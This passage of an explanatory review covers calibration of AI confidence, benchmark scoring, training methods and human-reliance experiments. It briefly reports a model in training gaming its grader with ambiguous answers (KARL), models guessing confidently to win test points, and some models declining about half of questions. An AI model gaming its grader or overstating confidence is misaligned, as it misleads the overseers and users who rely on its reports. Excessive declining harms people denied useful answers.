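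*Discrimination* is the ability to give wrong answers lower scores than right ones. A model can be perfectly calibrated without it. In the example, 125 of the 200 answers, or 62.5%, are right. If the model had stated 62.5% every time, its ECE would be zero, but its scores wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns about this weakness of ECE.

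Many researchers therefore prefer the *Brier score*, which reflects both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better.

| Confidence stated for the two groups | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| 62.5% and 62.5% | 0 | 0.234 |
| 70% and 55% | 0 | 0.229 |

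The original percentages have a Brier score of 0.250, the same as stating 50% every time. The corrected percentages in the last row are the best of the three. With them, the agency would not act on answers that are right only 70% of the time, but it would have no answers that reach 80%. To produce such answers, the model would need better discrimination, with more of its right answers in the high-confidence group.

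### Measurements of current models

Michael and colleagues tested models on six sets of questions and found that they were most overconfident on the hard ones. In one set, LifeEval, models were given a person's sex and minimum age, and asked to guess the age at which the person would die and state the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. The true probability was calculated from American life tables. For a margin of one year, the models' average stated probability was 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% on average, and the true figure was 92.0%.

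Psychologists have long observed this *hard-easy effect* in people, whose confidence changes with difficulty, but less than their accuracy does. The error on the hardest LifeEval questions is fairly harmless in itself, because an estimate of 34% would not persuade anyone to accuse someone or operate on a patient. The same kind of error would do more damage in a hard case where the model's estimate was still 90%.

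Reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. Their stated confidence also correlated more strongly with the true probability (0.94 compared with 0.48). These results cover only numerical confidence. The researchers excluded 54 answers in which models hedged with phrases such as "maybe" or "I'm not sure" because they had not planned a way to score them.

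Some of these models are already out of date. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and scheduled the removal of o3 for August, according to its *Model Release Notes*. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 mostly newer models and found very large differences between them. It used 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, including some that no model could reasonably answer, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% confidence gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, roughly what a model would get if it always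 stated 95% confidence and was right 60% of the time.

Brier scores also depend on accuracy, so part of this spread reflects how many questions each model got right. But Flash-Lite's stated confidence was nearly always either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was severely overconfident on questions about physical situations and the exact wording of books. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question, so not all recent models are overconfident. Newer models were not always better, since Flash-Lite was among Google's most recent.

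Neither test directly measures how calibration changes on unfamiliar inputs, such as a scan from a new type of machine or behavior that no earlier spy has shown. There are reasons to expect it to get worse. Kalai and colleagues list questions that differ from the training data as a known source of errors, and Michael and colleagues suggest that models may lack relevant information without any sign that it is missing. If unfamiliar inputs affect models the way difficult questions do, accuracy will fall faster than confidence. Published tests may also overstate models' accuracy on new cases, because their training data may have included the answers to older question sets.

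### Why models are overconfident

A language model learns to predict text in *pretraining*, and developers then change its behavior in *post-training*. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to produce good calibration. If a model's high probabilities were all too high, lowering them would improve its predictions, so training would already have lowered them. OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. On multiple-choice questions, the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training with reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred outputs.

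Good calibration does not prevent errors. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern and can only be memorized. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model will get some of these facts wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a pretrained model can be expected to invent at least about 20% of birthdays. A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead, mostly because of how they are post-trained and tested.

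One suspected cause of overconfidence is training on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to produce answers that human raters prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible but made-up answer can earn more reward than one that admits ignorance.

Kalai and colleagues emphasize tests more. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, so a model that always guesses will outscore an equally capable one that sometimes answers "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found the same in four older tests that dominate public rankings. It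 adds that changing the scoring affects a model's training directly only if developers also use the test as training material.

Test scoring explains why models answer when they could decline. It explains less well why they state 88% rather than 79%, because these tests give no points for a stated percentage. Raters' preferences could explain both. But post-training does not always damage calibration. Reasoning models, which are commonly trained with rewards only for right answers, were better calibrated on LifeEval than chat models. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also describes research in which models trained on human feedback stated percentages that were more reliable than their token probabilities.

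### Rewarding models for declining to answer

The results of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, show the effect of scoring. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* reports how often each model was right, was wrong or declined to answer. The last three rows of the table follow from those figures.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
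| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right when it answered | 46% | 24% |
| Average score if an error loses 1 point | −0.04 | −0.51 |
| Average score if an error loses 4 points | −0.82 | −2.76 |

On the usual accuracy measure, o4-mini scores slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it made almost three times as many errors. When errors lose points, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores far higher. It still answered too often, because its score is negative and declining every question would have earned zero.

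Newer tests use such penalties. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) deducts one point for a wrong answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before they answer, deducts four. With a four-point penalty, answering is worthwhile only when a system is at least 80% confident, which is also the agency's threshold for an accusation. The companies whose systems were tested did not know about this penalty, so the results reflect how the products normally behave.

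Kalai and colleagues propose instead that a test's instructions state the penalty for a wrong answer. If the required confidence is t, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 4 points at 80% and 9 points at 90%. They argue that without a stated threshold no single model can be best for everyone, because some users want more answers and others want fewer errors. Outside tests, a model that declines to answer below a fixed confidence level effectively chooses a threshold for its user, and a level that suits a trivia question is too low for a decision to amputate. If the model gives a calibrated percentage, a surgeon can apply her own threshold.

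Models can also decline to answer too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-oss-20B declined roughly half of the questions, and the paper describes this as a serious limit on their usefulness. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable answers to 38.8% of the questions, but Llama declined about 31% and was wrong on 30%, while Gemma declined about 3% and was wrong on 59%.

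### Methods for improving stated confidence

The simplest remedy is *temperature scaling*, which leaves the classifier unchanged and divides its raw scores by a number chosen using cases with known outcomes. Dividing the lump's scores of 3.4 and 1.0 by 2 lowers the displayed probability from 92% to 77%, below the surgeon's threshold of 85%. Temperature scaling does not change the ranking of lumps from least to most suspicious, so it does not improve discrimination. It may also fail at a hospital whose patients differ from those used to choose the number.

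Another approach is to reward accurate confidence during training. In RLCR, the method that *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced, a model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 90% earns 0.45 on average, and stating 70% earns 0.49. The usual reward for right answers would be 0.70 in both cases, so the model would have no reason to state the lower figure.

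A model might avoid the penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence, but it would earn 0, compared with 0.49 for a good attempt with accurate confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this safeguard depends on the penalty having an upper limit. With an unlimited logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right and a stated confidence of 50% would earn about −0.19, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), extends the approach by also using the confidence a model states while it is reasoning.

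*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap* describes a method that changes a model's internal activity as it answers. The method reads the pattern in that activity that tracks accuracy and steers the model's stated confidence to match. This substantially lowered calibration error in every model the researchers tested.

Training a model to admit ignorance can go wrong if the grading is careless. *KARL* (2026) initially used a language model to grade each answer as right, wrong or an admission of uncertainty. The model in training learned to write ambiguous answers, which the grader could count as right if they contained the correct answer and as uncertain if they did not. The researchers then used fixed phrases such as "I don't know" to identify refusals before grading. Without such a check, training can produce hedges that protect the model's score but don't help a person decide whether to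 act.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. According to OpenAI's summary of its document, the Model Spec, it is better for a model "to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification" than to be confidently wrong. An update in August 2026 added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Since September 2025, the document has also covered models that take actions themselves. OpenAI wants these models to "minimize and disclose irreversible actions" and "prefer reversible approaches".

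*Claude's Constitution* (2026), by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, is a document Anthropic uses in training its Claude models. Anthropic describes it as setting "high standards of honesty". In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists "truthful" and "calibrated" first among the qualities this includes.

OpenAI calls its Model Spec a target and "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today". Guo and Wolfe (2026) measured how closely the company's models follow it in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, using 596 short test conversations. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, which also graded the responses, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. These percentages cover the whole Model Spec, from style to safety, so a model could score well overall and still express too little doubt. The conversations also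 involved simple, everyday situations, where a confident mistake is usually easy to correct.

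## Experiments with numerical confidence scores

An overstated percentage does harm only if people believe it. To test whether they do, researchers give participants a task, show them an AI's answer with its confidence score, and record whether they adopt the answer. Most participants are members of the public who work online for a small fee, often with a bonus for good answers. Nothing they do is irreversible, and a mistake costs them a few cents or dollars at most, so the results are better evidence about belief than about decision thresholds.

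In an early example, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy had people predict strangers' incomes with an AI's help. According to Fregosi and colleagues, participants were more likely to trust the AI when its confidence was above 80% and more skeptical when it was below 60%.

People can use a score in this way without making better decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave some participants only an AI's answer and others the answer with a probability for every option. The AI was right on six questions out of ten. On logic questions from the American law school admission test, participants who saw only the answer scored 48.5%, and those who also saw probabilities scored 47.0%. On visual puzzles, the group with probabilities scored highest, at 60.5%,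 but not significantly higher than the other groups with AI help. Each group had only 20 people, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### Scores that mislead

Fregosi and colleagues tested what happens when an AI's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. Their 184 participants first answered 20 five-option logic puzzles alone. They then saw a simulated AI's advice, labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people working alone in an earlier pilot were right about 26% of the time.

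The label was helpful on eight puzzles, where the AI was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. Participants' accuracy on these rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On the seven puzzles where the label was misleading, accuracy rose by only 2 points. The AI had medium confidence on the other five.

Low-confidence labels protected people from bad advice but also led many of them to reject good advice. In the study by Fregosi and colleagues, when people started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, the ratio of giving up the right answer to keeping it was 0.14 at low confidence and 0.46 at high confidence. When people started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, the ratio of keeping the wrong answer to correcting it was 5.96 at low confidence and 0.53 at high confidence.

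The researchers call the helpful labels calibrated and the misleading ones miscalibrated, but calibration is a property of a whole set of answers. Even a perfectly calibrated AI is sometimes wrong with high confidence. The difference between 20 points and 2 points shows how strongly people follow a label, not how much an organization would gain by calibrating its software. Each puzzle also had the same label for every participant, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles.

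*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a better estimate of how much calibration helps. The researchers varied the AI's average confidence and kept its accuracy at 70%. In the first experiment, 126 people decided whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They practiced on ten photos without learning the answers, and then judged 30 more. In the second experiment, the researchers told another 126 people during practice whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and showed them after each practice photo whether they had been right.

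| Help during practice | AI's average confidence | Participants who noticed the AI's miscalibration | Rate of adopting the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 60% | 29% | 40% | 6.5 points |
| No | 70% | does not apply | 57% | 11.9 points |
| No | 80% | 26% | 70% | 7.2 points |
| Yes | 60% | 76% | 45% | 7.0 points |
| Yes | 70% | does not apply | 59% | 12.5 points |
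| Yes | 80% | 74% | 46% | 8.0 points |

An overstatement of ten points is close to the average that Michael and colleagues measured in language models. Without help, about three-quarters of the participants with the overconfident AI failed to notice the overstatement, and it removed more than a third of the advice's benefit. With help, most people noticed, but their results hardly improved. They rejected more of the AI's wrong advice, but also more of its correct advice. They also trusted its answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before.

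The warning may have contributed to this overcorrection. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice the size of the actual error. The researchers also treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Their measure of misuse, which reflects following the AI when it is wrong, fell from 41% to 32% when people were warned about the overconfident AI. That improvement would matter much more if following the AI meant accusing an innocent person instead of naming the wrong city.

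### Trust after confident mistakes

People who learn the outcome of every decision may become cautious without being warned. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar et al., 2023) tested this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. The questions were about invented facts, so nobody could know the answers. Participants judged whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and learned the result immediately.

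For one group, the AI's confidence was a fairly good guide throughout to whether it was right. Another group saw ten questions like this, then five that the AI got wrong with 70–100% confidence, then 45 more like the first ten. The confident mistakes lowered the average bet from about 7 cents to 5. People also became worse at judging when the AI was right, and after the mistakes they won an average of 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 in the first group. Five correct answers with very low confidence reduced winnings slightly less, to 4.2 cents.

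People's judgment recovered faster than their willingness to bet. In the last 20 questions, people who had seen the five confident mistakes judged the AI correctly 90% of the time, almost as often as people who had seen none (92%), but they bet only 5.3 cents on average, compared with 6.8. People won the amount they bet if their judgment was correct and lost it if it was wrong, so those who cared only about their average winnings should have bet the full 10 cents whenever they thought they were probably right. The smaller bets may mean that people were less sure of their judgments, or that they now wanted more certainty before risking money, which would be a rise in their decision threshold.

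When the AI made confident mistakes only in mathematics or only in trivia, people lowered their bets on both subjects, though more on the one with the mistakes. A single confident mistake had no statistically significant effect on bets. Dhuliawala and colleagues warn that people who use a system only occasionally may react less strongly than people who answer 60 questions in one session.

When decisions are irreversible, this kind of learning can't undo the harm from earlier mistakes. An agency that became cautious after five confident mistakes would already have ruined the lives of five innocent people. Outcomes are often unknown, so the agency might never discover the mistakes. Its staff would then be more like the participants in the photo experiment who did not notice that the AI was overconfident.

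### Self-confidence drifts toward the AI's

An AI's confidence can also change how sure people are of their own judgment. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 Americans to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on details such as age, education and occupation. Each participant made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 more alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged 80.4%. People working without it were right about 64% of the time.

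In the middle stage, participants gave their own prediction and confidence for each question before they saw the AI's. Their average self-confidence moved closer to the AI's anyway, and in the last stage it was still closer than at the start. Some people became more confident and others less. The effect was similar whether the AI advised participants, shared the decision with them or made the decision while they watched.

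Half of the participants learned after each question whether they had been right. Feedback weakened the drift of their self-confidence toward the AI's confidence, and by the last stage the two were no longer significantly closer than at the start. Without feedback, the drift had not significantly faded by the end.

The drift harmed most people's calibration. When they worked with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI. As their confidence rose toward 80%, it moved further from their accuracy. In the first stage, people who were more accurate were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17). This relationship disappeared in the later stages, so self-confidence no longer helped identify who judged more accurately.

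Because of this drift, a person can reach the decision threshold without any new evidence. If an official would accuse an employee at 80% confidence, and her confidence in her own judgment drifts from 75% to 80%, she would now accuse someone she would previously have kept watching. This could happen even if the software never analyzed that employee.

The evidence for the drift is limited, however, because every participant worked with the same AI and no group worked without one. Practice could have changed people's confidence, and people who start with unusually high or low scores tend to move toward the middle anyway. A second group whose AI was equally accurate but had an average confidence of 60% would have made the test stronger.

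### When calibrated scores are hard to use

In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) cite Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's experiment as some of their evidence that people with AI help do not generally make better decisions. They argue that part of the problem is how the AI's confidence fits with the person's own. Even if the AI is perfectly calibrated, its confidence and the person's can combine in a way that leaves the person without a good threshold for deciding when to act.

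Suppose a player has to guess the color of a card drawn from a pile. She sees some of the cards, and then an AI gives the probability that the drawn card is red. There are four equally common kinds of pile:

| AI's probability of red | Cards the player sees | True probability of red |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | mostly black | 60% |
| 40% | mostly red | 20% |
| 60% | mostly black | 80% |
| 60% | mostly red | 40% |

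The AI is perfectly calibrated. When it gives a 40% chance of red, the true probability is either 60% or 20%, which average 40%, and the 60% cases work out the same way. But the cards the player sees are misleading. Her best strategy is to guess red whenever she sees mostly black and black whenever she sees mostly red, which would be right 70% of the time, but no sensible person would play like that. If she becomes more willing to guess red as either her own confidence or the AI's goes up, the best she can do is ignore her own cards and follow the AI, which is right 60% of the time.

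Something similar could happen at the security agency if spies made a better impression in interviews than innocent employees. The software's percentages might be right on average, but an official who combined them with her own impressions would misjudge employees.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measure the problem with the *maximum alignment error*. If a is the AI's confidence and h is the person's, it is the largest value of

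P(red | a, h) − P(red | a′, h′), where a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′.

This is the largest drop in the true probability that can occur when neither confidence goes down. In the example, it is 40 percentage points, because the true probability falls from 60% to 20%, or from 80% to 40%, as the player's own confidence in red rises. In earlier theoretical work, the two researchers showed that the shortfall from the best possible decisions is proportional to this error.

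The researchers tested the idea with a card game. Of their 703 participants, 302 supplied data for adjusting the AI and the rest played in four groups of about 100. In each of 24 rounds, players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the color of a card drawn at random. They then saw the AI's probability and could change their guess. Each correct guess won a point, worth £0.12, and each wrong guess lost one. Three groups had the same calibrated AI but saw cards that were misleading to different degrees. The maximum alignment error was 0.20 in the worst of these groups, and 0.10 and 0.06 in the other two.

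When players' first guess was not the best one, they switched to the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the worst-aligned group. Yet in the rounds played, the AI's calibration error was lowest in the worst-aligned group (0.036, compared with 0.055 and 0.090), so a developer who looked only at calibration would have chosen the version that helped people least.

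The result only partly supports the theory. The researchers also calculated the best score a sensible player could have achieved, and it was almost the same in every group. So the limit the theory describes cannot explain most of the difference. Another possible reason is that the AI disagreed with players' first guesses more often in the better-aligned groups, which gave those players more chances to correct a mistake.

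For the fourth group, the researchers took the worst version and recalibrated the AI's probabilities separately for each level of the players' own confidence. This cut the maximum alignment error to 0.12 but improved final guesses by only about 2 percentage points. The method also requires many past cases that record both the person's confidence and the true outcome, and few organizations have such records for irreversible decisions.

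### Too little weight and too little effort

The experiments described so far suggest that people believe confident AI systems too readily. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found the opposite tendency in a much larger experiment, in which 1,501 Americans judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, could search the internet, and gave their own probability on a slider. They earned 35 cents for each correct judgment, and more accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of winning an extra $20.

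Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI alone (73.3%). But they did better than the AI when it was uncertain and worse when it was confident. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, participants were right 62% of the time. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following the AI.

The researchers then asked whether people distrusted the AI or overrated their own evidence. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. Using data from a second experiment, the researchers estimated that correcting people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would raise it by only 0.1 points. By contrast, the radiologists whom Agarwal and Moehring studied earlier gave too little weight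 to the AI and showed no sign of overconfidence in themselves. One suggested explanation is that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice.

A simple model shows how these habits affect a decision. If the AI's evidence and the person's own are independent, and true and false are equally likely beforehand, her final odds should be the AI's odds multiplied by her own. With weights b and c for the two sources, the formula becomes

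final odds = (AI's odds)^b × (own odds)^c.

Correct weights are both 1. Agarwal and colleagues estimate b at 0.8 and c at 1.6 for the fact-checkers, and 0.26 and 0.87 for the radiologists. These weights give the following results:

| AI's probability | Probability from her own evidence | Correct combination | With fact-checkers' weights | With radiologists' weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 25% | 75% | 50% | 41% |
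| 90% | 75% | 96% | 97% | 82% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 85% | 72% |

When her own evidence contradicts the AI, both sets of weights keep her from acting. But when the AI is uncertain and the evidence supports only 75% confidence, the fact-checkers' weights raise her confidence to 85%, enough for the surgeon in the earlier example to operate. People who give an AI too little weight are therefore not always cautious, because they may do so out of overconfidence in themselves.

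The fact-checkers also made less effort when the AI was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a probability of 100% than when it gave 50%, and they were less likely to consult other sources. People can search less because the AI is confident and still give its probability too little weight, because searching and weighing happen at different stages. A person first decides how long to look for evidence, and a confident AI makes her stop sooner. She then combines what she finds with the AI's probability, and relies too heavily on her own evidence even though she has collected less of it. Skitka's students in the flight simulator seem to have failed mostly at the first stage, since they followed the computer without looking at the other instruments.

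Underweighting is consistent with the experiments in which confident scores misled people. People can follow an AI more often as its confidence rises, but still less often than a calibrated score would justify. If the score is too high, even this partial response can lead them into a mistake.

In the fact-checking experiment, the reduced effort did little harm. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that seeing the AI's probability made people's own evidence only 0.1 percentage points less likely to point to the right answer. The drop was 2.7 points when the AI's probability was below 25%. But these tasks took less than a minute on average, and people could skip much more work in an investigation that takes weeks. The researchers cite a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which a more precise AI reduced effort by nearly 40%, and people did better with a less precise one.

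The better the model, the more accuracy people lose by underweighting its probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to predict how people would perform with GPT-5.6 Sol, which was right on 86.4% of the statements when it could search the internet. People who saw its probabilities and made the final decision would be right 83.0% of the time. Accuracy would be highest if the AI decided the cases in which it was confident and people decided the rest. That calculation treats every mistake as equally bad and assumes that the AI's probabilities are calibrated. An irreversible act usually requires a high probability, so it tends to arise in the cases where the AI is most confident and people spend the least time looking for contrary evidence.

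## Experiments with hedged wording, explanations and layout

Chatbots seldom show a percentage. They write fluent paragraphs, sometimes beginning with "I'm not sure, but", and readers have to judge from the prose how far to trust the answer. *U-Lens* (2026) lists studies in which verbalized uncertainty changed people's trust in an AI, their agreement with it and their performance. These do not always change together, because a person can say she trusts a system less and still do what it recommends. The most useful experiments therefore record both what people say and what they do. As in the experiments with percentages, most participants were members of the public, and none of their decisions were irreversible.

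### Hedged answers to medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. Participants could use any source they liked, including the internet. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted these answers from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong. One group saw plain answers. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The hedges were placed at random, so participants could not use them to tell which answers were wrong.

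| | No AI | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Right overall | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Right when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller, non-significant effects in the same direction. Most of the benefit came from questions the AI got wrong. On those, people made mistakes 67% of the time with plain answers, 52% with first-person hedges and 35% without the AI. First-person hedges did not make people less accurate when the AI was right. The group without the AI was still the most accurate overall, which is unsurprising because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

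Kim and colleagues also compared hedged with unhedged answers within each group, and here the impersonal hedge seemed to have the stronger effect, lowering agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%. The drop for first-person hedges, from 79.5% to 73.4%, was not significant. Perhaps "it's not clear" made people doubt one answer, while "I'm not sure" made them doubt the whole system. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, people in the first-person group were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group. People in the first-person group were also more likely to put the hedges down to the system's own limitations (20.7%, compared with 7.4%), and they were less keen to use it again.

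A questionnaire about trust would have missed much of this, because participants rated the system's ability and honesty at about 4 out of 5 whether or not it hedged. Their reports of their own behavior were also unreliable. In the raw data, participants said they had based their answer on reading the AI's linked sources for about two-thirds of the questions, but they clicked on those sources for only about a third. Some may have read only the link titles.

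The most encouraging result for irreversible decisions is that hedges made some people look for more evidence before deciding. In the first-person group, participants said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones. Impersonal hedges made people spend about 23 seconds longer on a question. But participants received $5 whatever they answered, and none of them were deciding about their own illness.

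### The same hedge in different contexts

People interpret a phrase such as "I'm pretty sure" partly by comparing it with what the system usually writes. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this with a trivia game in three experiments, each with a new group of 50 people. Players saw a question and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...". They could rely on the hidden answer, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say they would look it up later, which scored zero. The points did not affect their pay.

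In one experiment, each person played with two AI agents that used the same moderately confident phrases but otherwise sounded either certain or doubtful. Players relied on the moderate phrases about five percentage points more often when the doubtful agent used them. For "I'm pretty sure it's...", the difference was 20 points. Yet players rated the doubtful agent as less competent, and only 40% wanted to work with it again, compared with 74% for the confident one. An official used to doubtful-sounding software may therefore act on a phrase she would have questioned from a more confident-sounding system, even though she thinks less of the doubtful one.

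Players also relied on moderately confident phrases more often for college mathematics questions (58.5%) than for law questions (49.6%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because people still think of computers as good at calculation. Friendly greetings had a smaller effect. Adding "I'm happy to help!" raised reliance by 2.9 percentage points, and the average for five such greetings was 1.7. The researchers also report a 30% difference in reliance between people with different views of the friendly agent's competence, but this is a correlation and does not show that a greeting can change anyone's behavior by that much.

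In a 2025 study by Xu, Song and Lee, 156 people played Codenames, a word-guessing game, with help from a simulated language model that expressed high, medium or low uncertainty. Medium uncertainty led to the highest trust, satisfaction and performance, whether or not the model's advice was accurate. The trust result is worrying because it means a mild hedge can make people trust even an inaccurate system more. Kim and colleagues had warned of this, although first-person hedges reduced trust in their experiment.

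### Explanations and misplaced confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examines what people infer about an answer's accuracy from the explanation that chatbots usually give with it. Each of 301 Americans read a language model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now outdated. Participants saw only the text, not the models' internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities.

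When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates of the answers' accuracy were much less well calibrated than the models' internal confidence. The researchers call this difference the *calibration gap*. On the multiple-choice questions, it arose mainly because people overestimated the answers' accuracy. The researchers had chosen questions across a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50–63% of them. People who use a newer model for easier questions may overestimate its accuracy less.

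Participants were also worse than the models at telling right answers from wrong ones, a difference called the *discrimination gap*. To measure it, the researchers took every pair of one right and one wrong answer and calculated how often the right one had the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, while participants' confidence scored 59% to 60%. The models' explanations therefore conveyed little of the information the models had about which answers were likely to be wrong. Participants who thought they knew a subject well did no better than the others.

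A second experiment varied the stated confidence and length of the explanations. They began "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model, short ones had 24 to 34 words, and some gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. Each step down in stated confidence lowered participants' estimates, so people do understand verbalized uncertainty. But longer explanations raised their estimates without helping them distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination score was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, and the evidence favored no real difference. A longer answer could therefore push an official past her decision threshold without better evidence, as could the drift of her self-confidence toward an AI's.

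Steyvers and colleagues then used their existing data to examine whether matching the wording to the model's internal confidence would reduce both gaps. Participants had seen the three levels of wording regardless of the model's confidence, so the researchers kept only the estimates in which wording and confidence happened to match, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. Both gaps were considerably smaller in this selected data.

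However, participants' own answers did not improve. They had to answer the multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answers, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. They could often tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know a better one. Participants in Kim's experiment could search the internet, which may be why hedges helped them.

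The task also did not let participants decline to answer or wait for more evidence, which is the choice that matters most in irreversible decisions. A surgeon who reads "I am not sure this is malignant" can benefit from the warning without knowing the right diagnosis, because she can order a biopsy. Better discrimination might prevent harm for her even though it did not improve anyone's score in the experiment.

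Matching a model's wording to its confidence is still difficult. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) tested leading models, including GPT-5, and found that most expressed their confidence poorly in words, although carefully designed prompts improved them considerably. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) found that hedging by five commercial models depended heavily on the subject and the rest of the conversation. A model might therefore write "I'm not sure" because of how a user phrased the question.

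Steering a model's internal activity can improve its wording as well as its stated percentages. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) found that a single internal pattern controls how much doubt a model expresses, and that the expressed doubt was only moderately related to the model's actual uncertainty. Adjusting the pattern reduced confident false statements in short answers by about 30% on average. This result was measured in the models' answers, so it doesn't show how much more careful users would become.

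### Why explanations raise acceptance of wrong answers

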